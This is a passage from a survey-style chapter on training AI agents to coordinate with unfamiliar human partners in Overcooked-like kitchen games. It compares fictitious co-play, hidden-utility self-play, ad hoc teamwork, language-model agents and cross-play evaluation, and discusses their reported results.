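### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, keep the conventions but make the agent practise with many different ones. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

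1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners trained from different starting points develop different conventions, so in a ring-shaped kitchen some may go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Earlier versions of each partner stand in for people who are still learning. Freezing the partners forces the new agent to do all the adjusting.

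The unskilled partners turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups a pair delivered in 540 timesteps.

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the partners' neural networks as well brought no further improvement. Adding more partners helped up to a point. Deliveries with the human proxy rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents in the first stage to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

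In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the self-play, population or human-aware agents. Participants also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the human-aware agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). The fictitious co-play agent used the two pots about equally, as people do, while the others strongly favoured one. Some participants noticed that certain agents moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

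The result shows that an agent can learn to work with people without recordings of them. It is weaker evidence that recordings are a poor way to train an agent, because Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per layout for their human-aware agent and its proxy, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

Fictitious co-play assumes that people differ in their conventions and skill but all want the same thing. Each of the 96 partners either plays to earn the game's reward or hasn't yet learned how.

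### Partners with their own preferences

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where this assumption fails. In Distant Tomato, three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is more efficient.

When they ran fictitious co-play there, every partner learned to make only onion soup, and so did the final agent. If a human put tomatoes in a pot, the agent would add an onion and ruin the soup. More random starting points wouldn't necessarily help, because tomato soup earns fewer points than onion soup, so making it isn't an alternative convention for earning the most points.

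Yu and colleagues therefore gave some practice partners rewards of their own. Each partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of events:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event *k* has just happened, such as picking up a tomato, putting a dish on the counter or delivering a soup, and $w_k$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The training goes as follows:

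1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, train a partner to maximize its hidden reward while a second agent, learning alongside it, maximizes the game's reward.
3. Discard partners whose behaviour produces nearly the same events as another's.
4. Combine the remaining biased partners with an equal number of partners that pursue the game's reward, for a total of 36.
5. Train the final agent with partners from this pool to maximize the game's reward.

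The researchers call this hidden-utility self-play. They prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward. But the proof allows any reward function, while the method covers only weighted sums of listed events, and it doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent during a game.

The table shows results from Distant Tomato. The first column is the score with a scripted cook that only puts tomatoes in pots. The other columns come from games with people and give the average number of times the agent put a right or wrong ingredient into a pot that already held some tomatoes. Both "diversity" methods are variants of fictitious co-play that push the practice partners to behave differently from one another.

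| Training method | Score with scripted tomato cook | Right ingredient | Wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.37 |
| Maximum-entropy diversity | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.41 |
| Trajectory diversity | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.38 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 277.9 | 1.41 | 0.21 |

The new agent gave up very little when people made onion soup, scoring 340 compared with 344 for fictitious co-play.

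Sixty volunteers took part, divided among five layouts. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. In free play they clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden-utility self-play. When they played for points, it did about as well as the others in the two simpler onion kitchens and significantly better in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions across the counter more often. It also scored 383 in a kitchen with three pots and three kinds of soup, compared with 317 to 324 for the others.

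The gains were much smaller with Carroll and colleagues' imitation programs, which had learned from onion-only games. In Counter Circuit, maximum-entropy diversity did slightly better than hidden-utility self-play. Testing with only these programs would not have shown most of the benefit.

Those tests also show how much a score depends on implementation quality. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the best result in earlier papers was 141 points. Yu and colleagues' version of fictitious co-play scored 283 with the same human proxy, and their new method scored 300. A higher score in a newer paper is therefore weak evidence of a better method unless the researchers retrained the older methods with equal care.

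### Changing the kitchen

Fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play train a separate agent for each kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead train one agent only through self-play and change the kitchen from game to game.

The first test was a simple game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares. They earn 3 points for each timestep they stand on different green squares, and they lose 1 point every timestep. Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and fail with partners that settled on the opposite one. An agent trained by fictitious co-play can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails if the squares move to places it has never seen.

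Jha and colleagues' method, cross-environment cooperation, changes the starting positions and the green squares at the beginning of each game. An agent trained this way scored 0.931 out of 1 with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen. Even an ideal partner would score only 0.955, because reaching the squares takes three steps. The agent also did well on 100 other new grids.

They then wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different Overcooked kitchens, all solvable. Writing $J(\pi_1, \pi_2; m)$ for the score of two policies in kitchen *m*, the two training goals are

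$$\text{fictitious co-play:}\quad \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p}\big[J(\pi, \pi_p; m)\big] \qquad \text{cross-environment:}\quad \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi, \pi; m)\big]$$

The first averages over partners $\pi_p$ in one kitchen, and the second averages over kitchens with a copy of the agent as the only partner. The second works with strangers only if the habits that help in many kitchens are also ones that other partners share. For example, "don't stand in a doorway your partner needs" is useful in almost any kitchen, and people do it too, whereas "always use the top pot" doesn't help in a kitchen with one pot.

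With human partners, the resulting agent scored higher than population-trained agents, and participants rated its cooperation above that of every other method tested. But some arbitrary rules, such as "go clockwise", work in any kitchen where there is something to walk around, so varying the kitchen does not discourage the agent from using them.

### Changing both

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that such rules do survive. They used cross-environment cooperation to train several agents separately, then put each in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, facing up and holding an onion. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

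Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared training methods in a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved to new places. Cross-environment agents handled new places well with a familiar partner but did worse with an unfamiliar one. When both the places and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang, Liang and colleagues' own method. Varied environments had been enough in Jha and colleagues' game, where the agents had to go to different squares, so whether they are enough seems to depend on the task.

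The new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines varied partners with varied kitchens. The researchers first train six partners in self-play across many generated kitchens, keeping versions from early, middle and late in training. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues had tried this combination without getting good results from standard models.

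Zhang, Liang and colleagues therefore added a prediction task. The agent keeps a summary *z* of the game so far. From *z* and its own action $a_t$, it has to predict the next state of the kitchen, and it loses reward when the prediction is poor:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{m,\, \pi_p}\big[J(\pi, \pi_p; m)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(s_{t+1} \mid z, a_t)\big]$$

The number λ sets the weight of the prediction task. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can predict it well only if *z* contains information about the partner. Without the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

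The human study had 73 participants, each assigned to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They played one 200-timestep game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. The methods were Cross-Environment Co-Play, fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy diversity, cross-environment cooperation, CoMeDi (another method for making practice partners differ) and PACE (which rewards the agent for identifying its partner). Teams with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other five. People also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the other agents, and said it got in their way less.

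This is a strong result because the agent had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically in the kitchen where they were tested. But it covers only two layouts, and in both the cooks can circulate in either direction. Each person also played only one game with each agent, at half the usual length, so the study doesn't show whether the lead would last once people had learned an agent's habits.

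More varied partners probably don't explain the lead. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how differently the practice partners acted in the same situations, with 0 meaning they acted identically. Averaged over the five standard layouts, the partners in their own method scored 0.30, about the same as those in fictitious co-play, and CoMeDi's scored 0.43.

The agent did learn something about its partners, since the researchers could use its summary *z* to tell better than chance whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training. Their accuracy improved as the game went on. With human partners, the estimates from *z* loosely matched how experienced the participants said they were. The agent also acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring scene, one pot needed one more onion and a closer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the closer pot and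 left its partner to add the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tended to fill the pot that needed only one, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues caution that the summary captures general skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next.

### What a fixed reward leaves out

In all these methods, the designers define success in advance by fixing the agent's reward, so the agent only has to learn how to achieve it alongside someone else. Strouse and colleagues state that their agents are designed to collaborate on a single task, not to infer human preferences in general.

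An agent trained with hidden-utility self-play helps a cook who prefers tomatoes make tomato soup, but it does so because tomato soup also earns 20 points. Yu and colleagues tested another scripted cook, who only puts onions on the counters. In Counter Circuit, their agent scored 107.5 with this partner, compared with 63.7 for fictitious co-play. Only soup earns points, so the higher score doesn't benefit the cook if she wants the onions left on the counters.

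The difference between fitting in with this cook and helping her comes down to one term. Write $\pi_w$ for a partner with hidden reward $R_w$, and $J(\pi, \pi_w \mid R)$ for the total that the pair earns under reward *R*. Yu and colleagues train the agent to maximize the left-hand expression, while an assistance game uses the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[J(\pi, \pi_w \mid R_{\text{game}})\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_w\big[J(\pi, \pi_w \mid R_w)\big]$$

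The left-hand objective gives the agent a reason to learn what the cook wants only when this helps it serve soup. The agent can't do well on the right-hand objective without learning what the cook wants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their building assistant on an objective like the right-hand one, with a different house as the hidden goal in each game.

If this change were made in the kitchen, the designer would still have to decide which hidden rewards the practice partners can have. Yu and colleagues' list of events covers only onions, tomatoes, dishes and soups, so no practice partner could have taught the agent a rule about knives.

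## Adjusting to a new partner during the task

Training with varied partners gives an agent habits that suit many people, but each job pairs it with a particular person. A cook who plates everything but never chops needs different help from one who chops everything but never plates, and the agent has to infer which kind of partner it has before the job ends.

### The ad hoc teamwork challenge

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed this problem, called ad hoc teamwork, as a challenge for the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They limited it to tasks to which every teammate can contribute. In their example, a cyclist falls and is badly hurt in a park in a foreign country. The strangers who run to help all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or knows first aid, and they may not share a language. Someone with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless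 another helper turns out to be a doctor.

Mirsky and colleagues set out the assumptions that later research uses. The teammates haven't practised together or agreed on roles or signals beforehand. The designer controls one agent and can't change how the others make decisions, although the agent can influence them through its actions. Because the teammates share an overall objective, the agent has to learn how its partner works rather than what the goal is.

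Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two such agents. The tester draws a team from a pool of competent teammates, removes one member at random, and has each agent fill that place in turn on the same task. After many teams and tasks, the agent with the higher total score is the better teammate for that pool. In the kitchen, the tester would take a pair of cooks who make enough soup and replace one with the agent. The result depends on the pool, since an agent that does better with careful cooks may do worse with hasty ones.

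They imagined the finished agent with a toolbox, containing a tool for each class of teammates and a method for recognising which class it was working with. Type-based methods follow this plan closely.

### A library of partner types

A type is a complete policy that a partner might follow. Two cooks with the same goal can be different types, for example because one walks clockwise round the kitchen and the other anticlockwise. A type-based agent works as follows:

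1. Before the task, the designer collects a library of types. Experts can write them by hand, or a program can learn them from recordings or produce them by reinforcement learning. According to Mirsky and colleagues, one research team used programs that students had written for an assignment.
2. For each type *τ*, the agent needs a best response, which is the policy that scores highest with that type as partner.
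3. The agent gives each type a starting probability, often the same for all.
4. After each action by the partner, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in goal inference, with each type's policy giving the probability of the action.
5. It plays the best response to the most probable type, then returns to step 4.

In symbols, with $\pi_\tau$ for the policy of type *τ* and *J* for the expected total reward, the best response in step 2 is

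$$\pi^*_\tau = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi_\tau, \pi)$$

Suppose the library for the ring-shaped kitchen holds a clockwise type and an anticlockwise type, and each moves in its own direction with probability 0.9 at every step. After the partner takes one clockwise step, the agent assigns 90% probability to the clockwise type, and after two it assigns 99%. It can then walk the same way as its partner.

Some agents plan their responses to the teammate types during the task instead of using stored responses. Mirsky and colleagues recommend this when the team may be a new mixture of familiar individuals. Stored policies work better when the number of possible situations is very large, as in soccer.

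### PLASTIC and robot soccer

*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) describes PLASTIC–Policy, a type-based agent for simulated robot soccer. The agent first plays exploratory games with each team in its library. From these games, it learns a policy for playing with that team and records what the team did in each situation.

When the agent joins an unfamiliar team, it looks through each old team's record for the situation most like the current one. It compares what happened next in the record with what has just happened on the field, and turns the difference into a probability *P* that the old team would have acted this way. It then adjusts the old team's weight *w* and normalises:

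$$w \leftarrow w\,\big(1 - \eta\,(1 - P)\big), \qquad \eta = 0.1$$

Barrett and Stone chose this rule over Bayes' rule because a single wrong prediction can reduce the Bayesian probability of a similar team to zero. Under their rule, even an action that is impossible according to the record reduces a team's weight by only 10%.

The PLASTIC rule takes much longer than Bayes' rule to strongly favor one type. Suppose one type gives each action the partner takes a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. If both types start with equal weight, Bayes' rule puts 95% of the weight on the better type after 8 actions, while the PLASTIC rule needs 140. At the start of a game, this delay matters less than it seems, because the agent follows whichever type has more weight, however small the lead.

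In the soccer test, attackers had 50 seconds to score. The small version had two attackers against two defenders and the full one had four against five, counting the goalkeeper. The teammates came from seven existing teams, including six of the top eight in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league. Their programmers had never planned for an unfamiliar teammate, so the test is fairer than one in which the researchers write the teammates.

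Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, added a version that plans with models of earlier teammates and tested it with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a simpler pursuit game. They report that in both games the agent found similarities between old and new teammates that nobody had designed and used them to adapt quickly. All the teammates were programs, and the agent knew the rules and the objective in advance.

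### Partners who fit no type or change

PLASTIC assumes that a new partner resembles an old one, but its update doesn't check this. The probabilities it assigns to the types always add up to 1, so some type gets the highest probability even if all of them are wrong.

An agent that matches its partner to a library of known types can become nearly certain of a type that predicts the partner worse than chance. Suppose a cook in Overcooked, who has six possible actions at each step, behaves unlike any type in the library. Type A gives each action she takes a probability of 0.10, and type B gives it 0.05. If the agent starts with even odds, then after ten actions the odds on A are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, so the agent is 99.9% sure of A. Random guessing would have predicted her better, since it gives every action a probability of 0.17.

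A simple precaution is to add a type that acts at random. After the same ten actions, this type would have over 99% of the probability, so the agent could infer that it doesn't know this cook. It could then stick to help that suits almost anyone, such as fetching a plate.

A partner who changes type causes a different problem, because the agent still counts evidence from before the change. Suppose a cook fills pots for 100 steps and then starts washing dishes, and each action again has probability 0.6 under the right type and 0.4 under the wrong one. Each step of washing cancels the evidence from one step of pot-filling, so the agent needs another 100 steps before washing becomes the more probable type.

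TALENTS, an agent that Goel and colleagues used for comparison, handles this with a "fixed-share" update. After each observation, it shares a little probability among all the types so that none falls too low to recover. If the agent in the example shared out 2% at every step, washing would never fall below about 3% and would overtake pot-filling 8 steps after the cook changed.

People also change because of what the agent does. Stone and colleagues describe a case in which the agent knows how good every option is, while its partner has fewer options and repeats whatever has worked best so far. Suppose the agent's own best option earns 10 points. Its partner had bad luck with an option that is really worth 8, so it keeps choosing one worth 4. The agent can use the 8-point option once to show its value. The agent gives up 2 points on that turn, but if the partner switches, the pair earns 4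 more points on every later turn.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tested what happens when both sides adapt. Two cooks had to make one of three salads without talking, each supplying one ingredient. Existing adaptive agents succeeded in 95% of episodes with partners that stuck to one salad. With partners that adapted to them, they succeeded in only 35% to 56%, since neither cook starts when both wait to see what the other will make.

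Biswas and colleagues train agents in layers. They first write simple partners that each make a fixed salad. Agents trained with these partners learn to wait and then follow. They then freeze these followers and train the final agent with them, and it learns to go first. The final agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with new adaptive partners. In a study with 25 people, it delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE, the strongest of the existing agents.

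Much of this success came from the final agent leading its partner. With the adaptive partners, it committed to a salad first in about 80% of episodes, and its partner then usually made the same one. This works well when any salad will do. But if a person privately wanted the lettuce salad, an agent that started on the tomato one could steer her away from it without learning her preference. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals for future work.

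Their agent sometimes tried to learn about its partner. When partners could make only some of the salads, it picked up one ingredient and held it. Partners who could use that ingredient fetched the matching one after 12 steps instead of 29. When the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the agent switched in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of those succeeded.

### Language-model agents and ProAgent

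A language model can guess at a partner's intention without a library of types, because its training text already describes a great many people doing a great many jobs. ProAgent, which Ceyao Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, set a pattern that several later agents follow. Goel and colleagues adapted it to a kitchen that makes burritos, where it works like this:

1. A program describes the kitchen in text: where both cooks stand, what they hold, the orders, and what is cooking.
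2. The language model infers what its partner is probably about to do from the partner's position, the object in their hands and the stations nearby.
3. It chooses a skill for itself, such as washing a plate, from a list of those currently possible. The prompt tells it to avoid duplicating the partner's work when something else would help more.
4. An ordinary program turns the skill into moves.
5. When the skill ends, fails or runs out of time, the program writes a new description and the model plans again.

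Hypothetical Minds, another agent in Goel and colleagues' comparison, is closer to a library of types, but the model writes the types itself. It keeps several guesses about the partner's strategy in plain words and uses each to predict what the partner will do next. A guess with score *v* moves to $v + 0.3(1 - v)$ after a correct prediction and to $v + 0.3(-1 - v)$ after a wrong one. Once a guess's score passes 0.7, the agent stops generating new guesses.

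A guess that starts at 0 passes this threshold after four correct predictions in a row, with a score of 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers the score to 0.23, so the agent can abandon an outdated guess much faster than PLASTIC could. But a single odd move by the partner may also make it abandon a good one.

Whether ProAgent outperforms agents trained by reinforcement learning depends on the kitchen layout. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) paired ProAgent with six kinds of artificial partner in the five standard Overcooked layouts. ProAgent clearly beat the trained agents in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages but had no clear lead in the other three.

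Querying a large model during play also takes time, while the other cook keeps moving. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the language model to write a set of if-then rules before the game. Some of the rules predict the partner's behaviour, and the rest choose the agent's action. During play the agent only follows the rules, which made its decisions 97% faster than the average of ProAgent and a similar agent.

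### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

In Goel and colleagues' version of ProAgent, a change in the partner's behaviour alone doesn't interrupt a skill. If the agent sets off to cook rice and its partner then starts cooking rice too, the agent carries on until its own skill ends.

Goel and colleagues' own agent, BayesBeliefAgent, which tracks its partner's skill with a small Bayesian program, can interrupt itself. Before updating its probabilities, it checks how likely the partner's recent actions were under its current best estimate. The order matters, because after the update the estimate may already have shifted to fit the new actions. The agent drops its skill and asks the language model for a new plan only if all of the following are true:

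- the partner's recent actions had a probability below 0.04 under the estimate
- the estimate had stayed the same for three updates
- the agent was at least 65% sure of it
- the agent is in the middle of a skill
- at least six steps have passed since the last interruption

Much like the random type in the library example, the 0.04 threshold tests whether the best explanation is any good, as well as whether it beats the others.

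The researchers tested the agent with 12 artificial partners they trained to like or dislike particular jobs, such as washing plates or chopping. They counted a skill as helpful if it complemented what the partner was doing. The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with an agent they label ProAgent.

| Kitchen | Agent | Identified partner's skill | Unhelpful skill despite correct estimate | Helpful skill within three steps of a contradiction | Same skill as partner |
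|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 20% | 66% | 15% |
| Open | "ProAgent" | 78% | 41% | 39% | 30% |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 71% | 28% | 54% | 23% |
| Ring | "ProAgent" | 71% | 38% | 43% | 30% |
| Forced Coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 61% | 42% | 31% | 37% |
| Forced Coordination | "ProAgent" | 60% | 47% | 26% | 41% |

The two agents' estimates were about equally accurate, but BayesBeliefAgent was better at acting on correct estimates, by 21 percentage points in the open kitchen, 10 in the ring kitchen and 5 in Forced Coordination.

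The comparison agent may be BayesBeliefAgent with interruption switched off, rather than ProAgent. The caption to a more detailed version of these figures describes it that way, and the differences match those Goel and colleagues report for that variant in all seven settings. If the caption is right, the table provides little evidence about ProAgent, but it is a better test of interruption because the two agents are otherwise the same.

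In the open kitchen with partners who cared about plating and washing, the agent scored 1,080 with no estimate of its partner's skill. Giving the language model an estimate raised the score to 1,190. Using the estimate only to trigger interruptions raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. But across seven settings, adding interruptions to an agent that already gave the model its estimate produced a statistically reliable gain in score in only two.

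Replanning more often didn't reliably help. In the same setting, an agent that replanned whenever the partner finished a skill or picked up something relevant did so 169 times per game and scored 1,510, while BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself twice. Two interruptions seem too few to matter so much in a game of 2,400 steps, when a skill runs for at most about 30. An early change of plan might alter the rest of the game, but Goel and colleagues don't show that it does.

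A fixed table determines which skills count as helpful, regardless of the state of the kitchen. Doing the same job as the partner always counts as unhelpful, even if the kitchen needs two more portions of rice.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, although one of these was almost a tie (398 to 395). In the ring kitchen with partners who preferred fetching ingredients, TALENTS scored 1,237 and BayesBeliefAgent 506. BayesBeliefAgent won clearly in the other two, both in the open kitchen, but hardly scored at all in Forced Coordination. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's planning, and replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 didn't consistently help. They haven't yet tested the agent with people.

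Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. Goel and colleagues take this distinction from a 2025 position paper by Riemer and colleagues, which calls predicting a partner's behavior "literal theory of mind" and adapting to the partner "functional theory of mind." An agent that correctly reports "she is fetching a plate" but then fetches another plate for the same soup has only the literal kind.

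Acting on a prediction can also lower performance if the prediction is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues compared their full set of rules with a version that predicted the partner's behaviour but didn't use the prediction when choosing an action. With artificial partners, the second version scored higher in three of the five kitchens. With people, the full version had the highest average score in all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the artificial partners' actions may have been harder to interpret.

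## Testing whether the agent understood its partner

A joint score alone doesn't show whether an agent understood its partner. Suppose a cook and an agent serve ten soups. The agent may have noticed that the cook likes filling pots and left them to her, or it may have made all ten soups itself while she kept out of its way, and the score would be the same. A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent can know which soup the cook wants and still be slow at making it.

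In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two players in Overcooked relied on each other's actions. They paired leading agents with human models and with real people. Reliance was consistently low, and pairs that earned more reward didn't necessarily work better as a team. A high score is therefore poor evidence of cooperation. Low reliance doesn't prove a misunderstanding, though, since the best plan in a roomy kitchen may be to work separately.

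Counting who does which job is more informative. *PopGen* (2026) reports these counts for agents paired with scripted partners. With a partner that only filled pots, a self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per game on average and never served a soup. With partners that plated and served but never fetched an onion, the self-play agent did almost nothing. The paper's proposed agent served about eight soups per game with a partner that filled and started the pots. With the partners that served, it put about five onions in pots and left the serving to them.

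Some kitchen benchmarks don't test whether an agent understands its partner. *DuoCook* (2026) uses one model to control both cooks, and notes that it measures outcomes rather than the quality of coordination.

### The button game

Comparing an agent's self-play and cross-play scores looks like a better test. If the agent does well with a copy of itself and badly with a stranger, the natural explanation is that it and the stranger learned different conventions, but *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show that another explanation is possible.

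Alice sees a pet, which is either a cat or a dog, and presses one of *N* buttons, numbered from 0. Each button controls two light bulbs. If she presses button *a*, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a + b, \qquad b = 0 \text{ for a cat},\ 1 \text{ for a dog}$$

Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. Both get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

Alice and Bob don't need a convention, because an even-numbered bulb means a cat whichever button Alice presses. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play and then swapped partners, the new pairs often failed. If Alice always presses button 3 in training, Bob only sees bulbs 6 and 7, so he hasn't learned what to do when a new Alice presses button 0 and bulb 1 lights up. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training, and he scored perfectly with every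 partner.

An agent can understand an unfamiliar partner and still fail, because she has put it in a situation that did not occur in its training.

### Training from a wider set of starting states

Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same thing was happening in the original Overcooked kitchens. They played with Carroll and colleagues' published agents and left plates on several counters. The agents then stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

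To test the idea, they trained ten agents as follows:

1. Pair every agent with every other, let them play, and save every tenth state of the kitchen.
2. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a saved state chosen at random.
3. Repeat both steps ten times over the course of training.

Ten other agents had the same amount of ordinary self-play. No agent in either group trained with a different agent, so no two of them could settle on a convention together. But the first group practiced continuing from positions a stranger might leave them in. The table gives average scores.

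| Layout | Ordinary: with copy | Ordinary: with stranger | Gap | Varied starts: with copy | Varied starts: with stranger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

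Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with strangers in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Two of the five layouts had no gap to explain. In Forced Coordination, varied starts removed 87% of the gap, which fully supports the conclusion. They removed 58% in Counter Circuit and only 40% in Coordination Ring, where the remaining 71 points equal three or four soups.

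The gap understates the improvement in Coordination Ring. The score with strangers doubled, but the score with copies also rose because some of the agents discovered a faster way to work. As a share of the score with a copy, the score with a stranger rose from 45% to 74% in Coordination Ring and from 36% to 76% in Counter Circuit. In both layouts, agents still score about a quarter less with a stranger than with a copy. Conventions could explain the remaining difference, especially in a ring with two equally good directions, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

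The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired with each other as unfamiliar test partners, so each agent had already practised with the kinds of trouble its test partners would cause. This setup is fine for diagnosing why self-play fails, but it doesn't show that the training would prepare an agent to work with a person.

A small gap between an agent's scores with copies of itself and with strangers isn't necessarily a good result either. Kang, Lee and colleagues (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026) trained practice partners that lost reward for coming near certain states, so they took different routes. In Counter Circuit, their agent scored 246 with copies and 168 with strangers, a gap of 78. Fictitious co-play had a gap of only 4, but it scored 103 and 107, so a stranger would still do better with Kang and colleagues' agent.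 In Coordination Ring, their agent scored 333 with copies and 316 with strangers, so a large gap there is avoidable. Their method varies both the partner's habits and the states the agent meets, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributes.

Researchers usually create the strangers for cross-play by running the same code again from a different random starting point. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether such strangers are too similar by comparing 11 versions of other-play with different neural networks and training settings. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from another. This is reassuring, but it covers one method in one game, Yokai, and all the strangers were still other-play agents, which differ far less from each other than from a person.

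### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

OvercookedV2 is also the name of the new environment Gessler and colleagues built. Each cook sees only the nearby squares. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it on a block that only one cook can see. An agent that can't see the block has to guess what to cook if it ignores its partner. The cooks can lose 20 points for a wrong delivery, so scores can fall below zero.

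The researchers designed three kinds of kitchen, which differ in how the recipe can get from one cook to the other:

- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, but pressing it costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button. The cooks find out only whether each delivery was correct, and have to work out a set of signals as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it through the ingredients she puts in the pot.

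The table gives average scores for the simpler version of each kitchen. All columns after the first show scores with strangers.

| Kitchen | Self-play, with copy | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

In the harder versions, the best scores with strangers were 6, 23 and 62. Self-play agents had learned private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup.

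Gessler and colleagues take these results as proof that meeting more states isn't enough to solve the new kitchens. The figures for Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol support this. But in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, varied starts cut the gap by 61%, from 138 to 54, which is more than in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Much of the failure even in this kitchen seems to come from unfamiliar states.

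Later work in the same kitchen supports the same conclusion. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a view centred on itself instead of a fixed map. Other-play then scored 117 with strangers, compared with the 47 reported by Gessler and colleagues, and ordinary self-play scored 104. Benintendi and colleagues found that agents using the fixed map had formed extra habits tied to particular positions in the room.

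Benintendi and colleagues' own method also shows each agent which part of the scene its partner is attending to, and trains it to attend to the same objects. Agents trained this way scored 143 with copies of themselves and 132 with unfamiliar partners, which nearly closed the gap between the two. However, the agents get this information directly from the partner's neural network, and a human cook couldn't supply it that way. The cook's gaze might provide similar information, but the researchers tested only artificial partners.

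### When human proxies mislead

Many researchers test their agents with human proxies because proxies cost almost nothing and behave the same way for every agent under test. Results with proxies sometimes match results with people. Kang and colleagues tested their agent with proxies and with 40 people, and it scored highest in all five standard layouts with both.

Testing with a proxy unfairly favors an agent that trained with a similar one. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that such an agent can easily exploit the test in ways that don't carry over to real people, and leaves these agents out of its proxy tests. The problem goes back to the first Overcooked experiments, by Carroll and colleagues. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that they made the practice partner and the test proxy by the same method, so the human-aware agent may have learned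 to handle the quirks of imitation programs as well as those of people.

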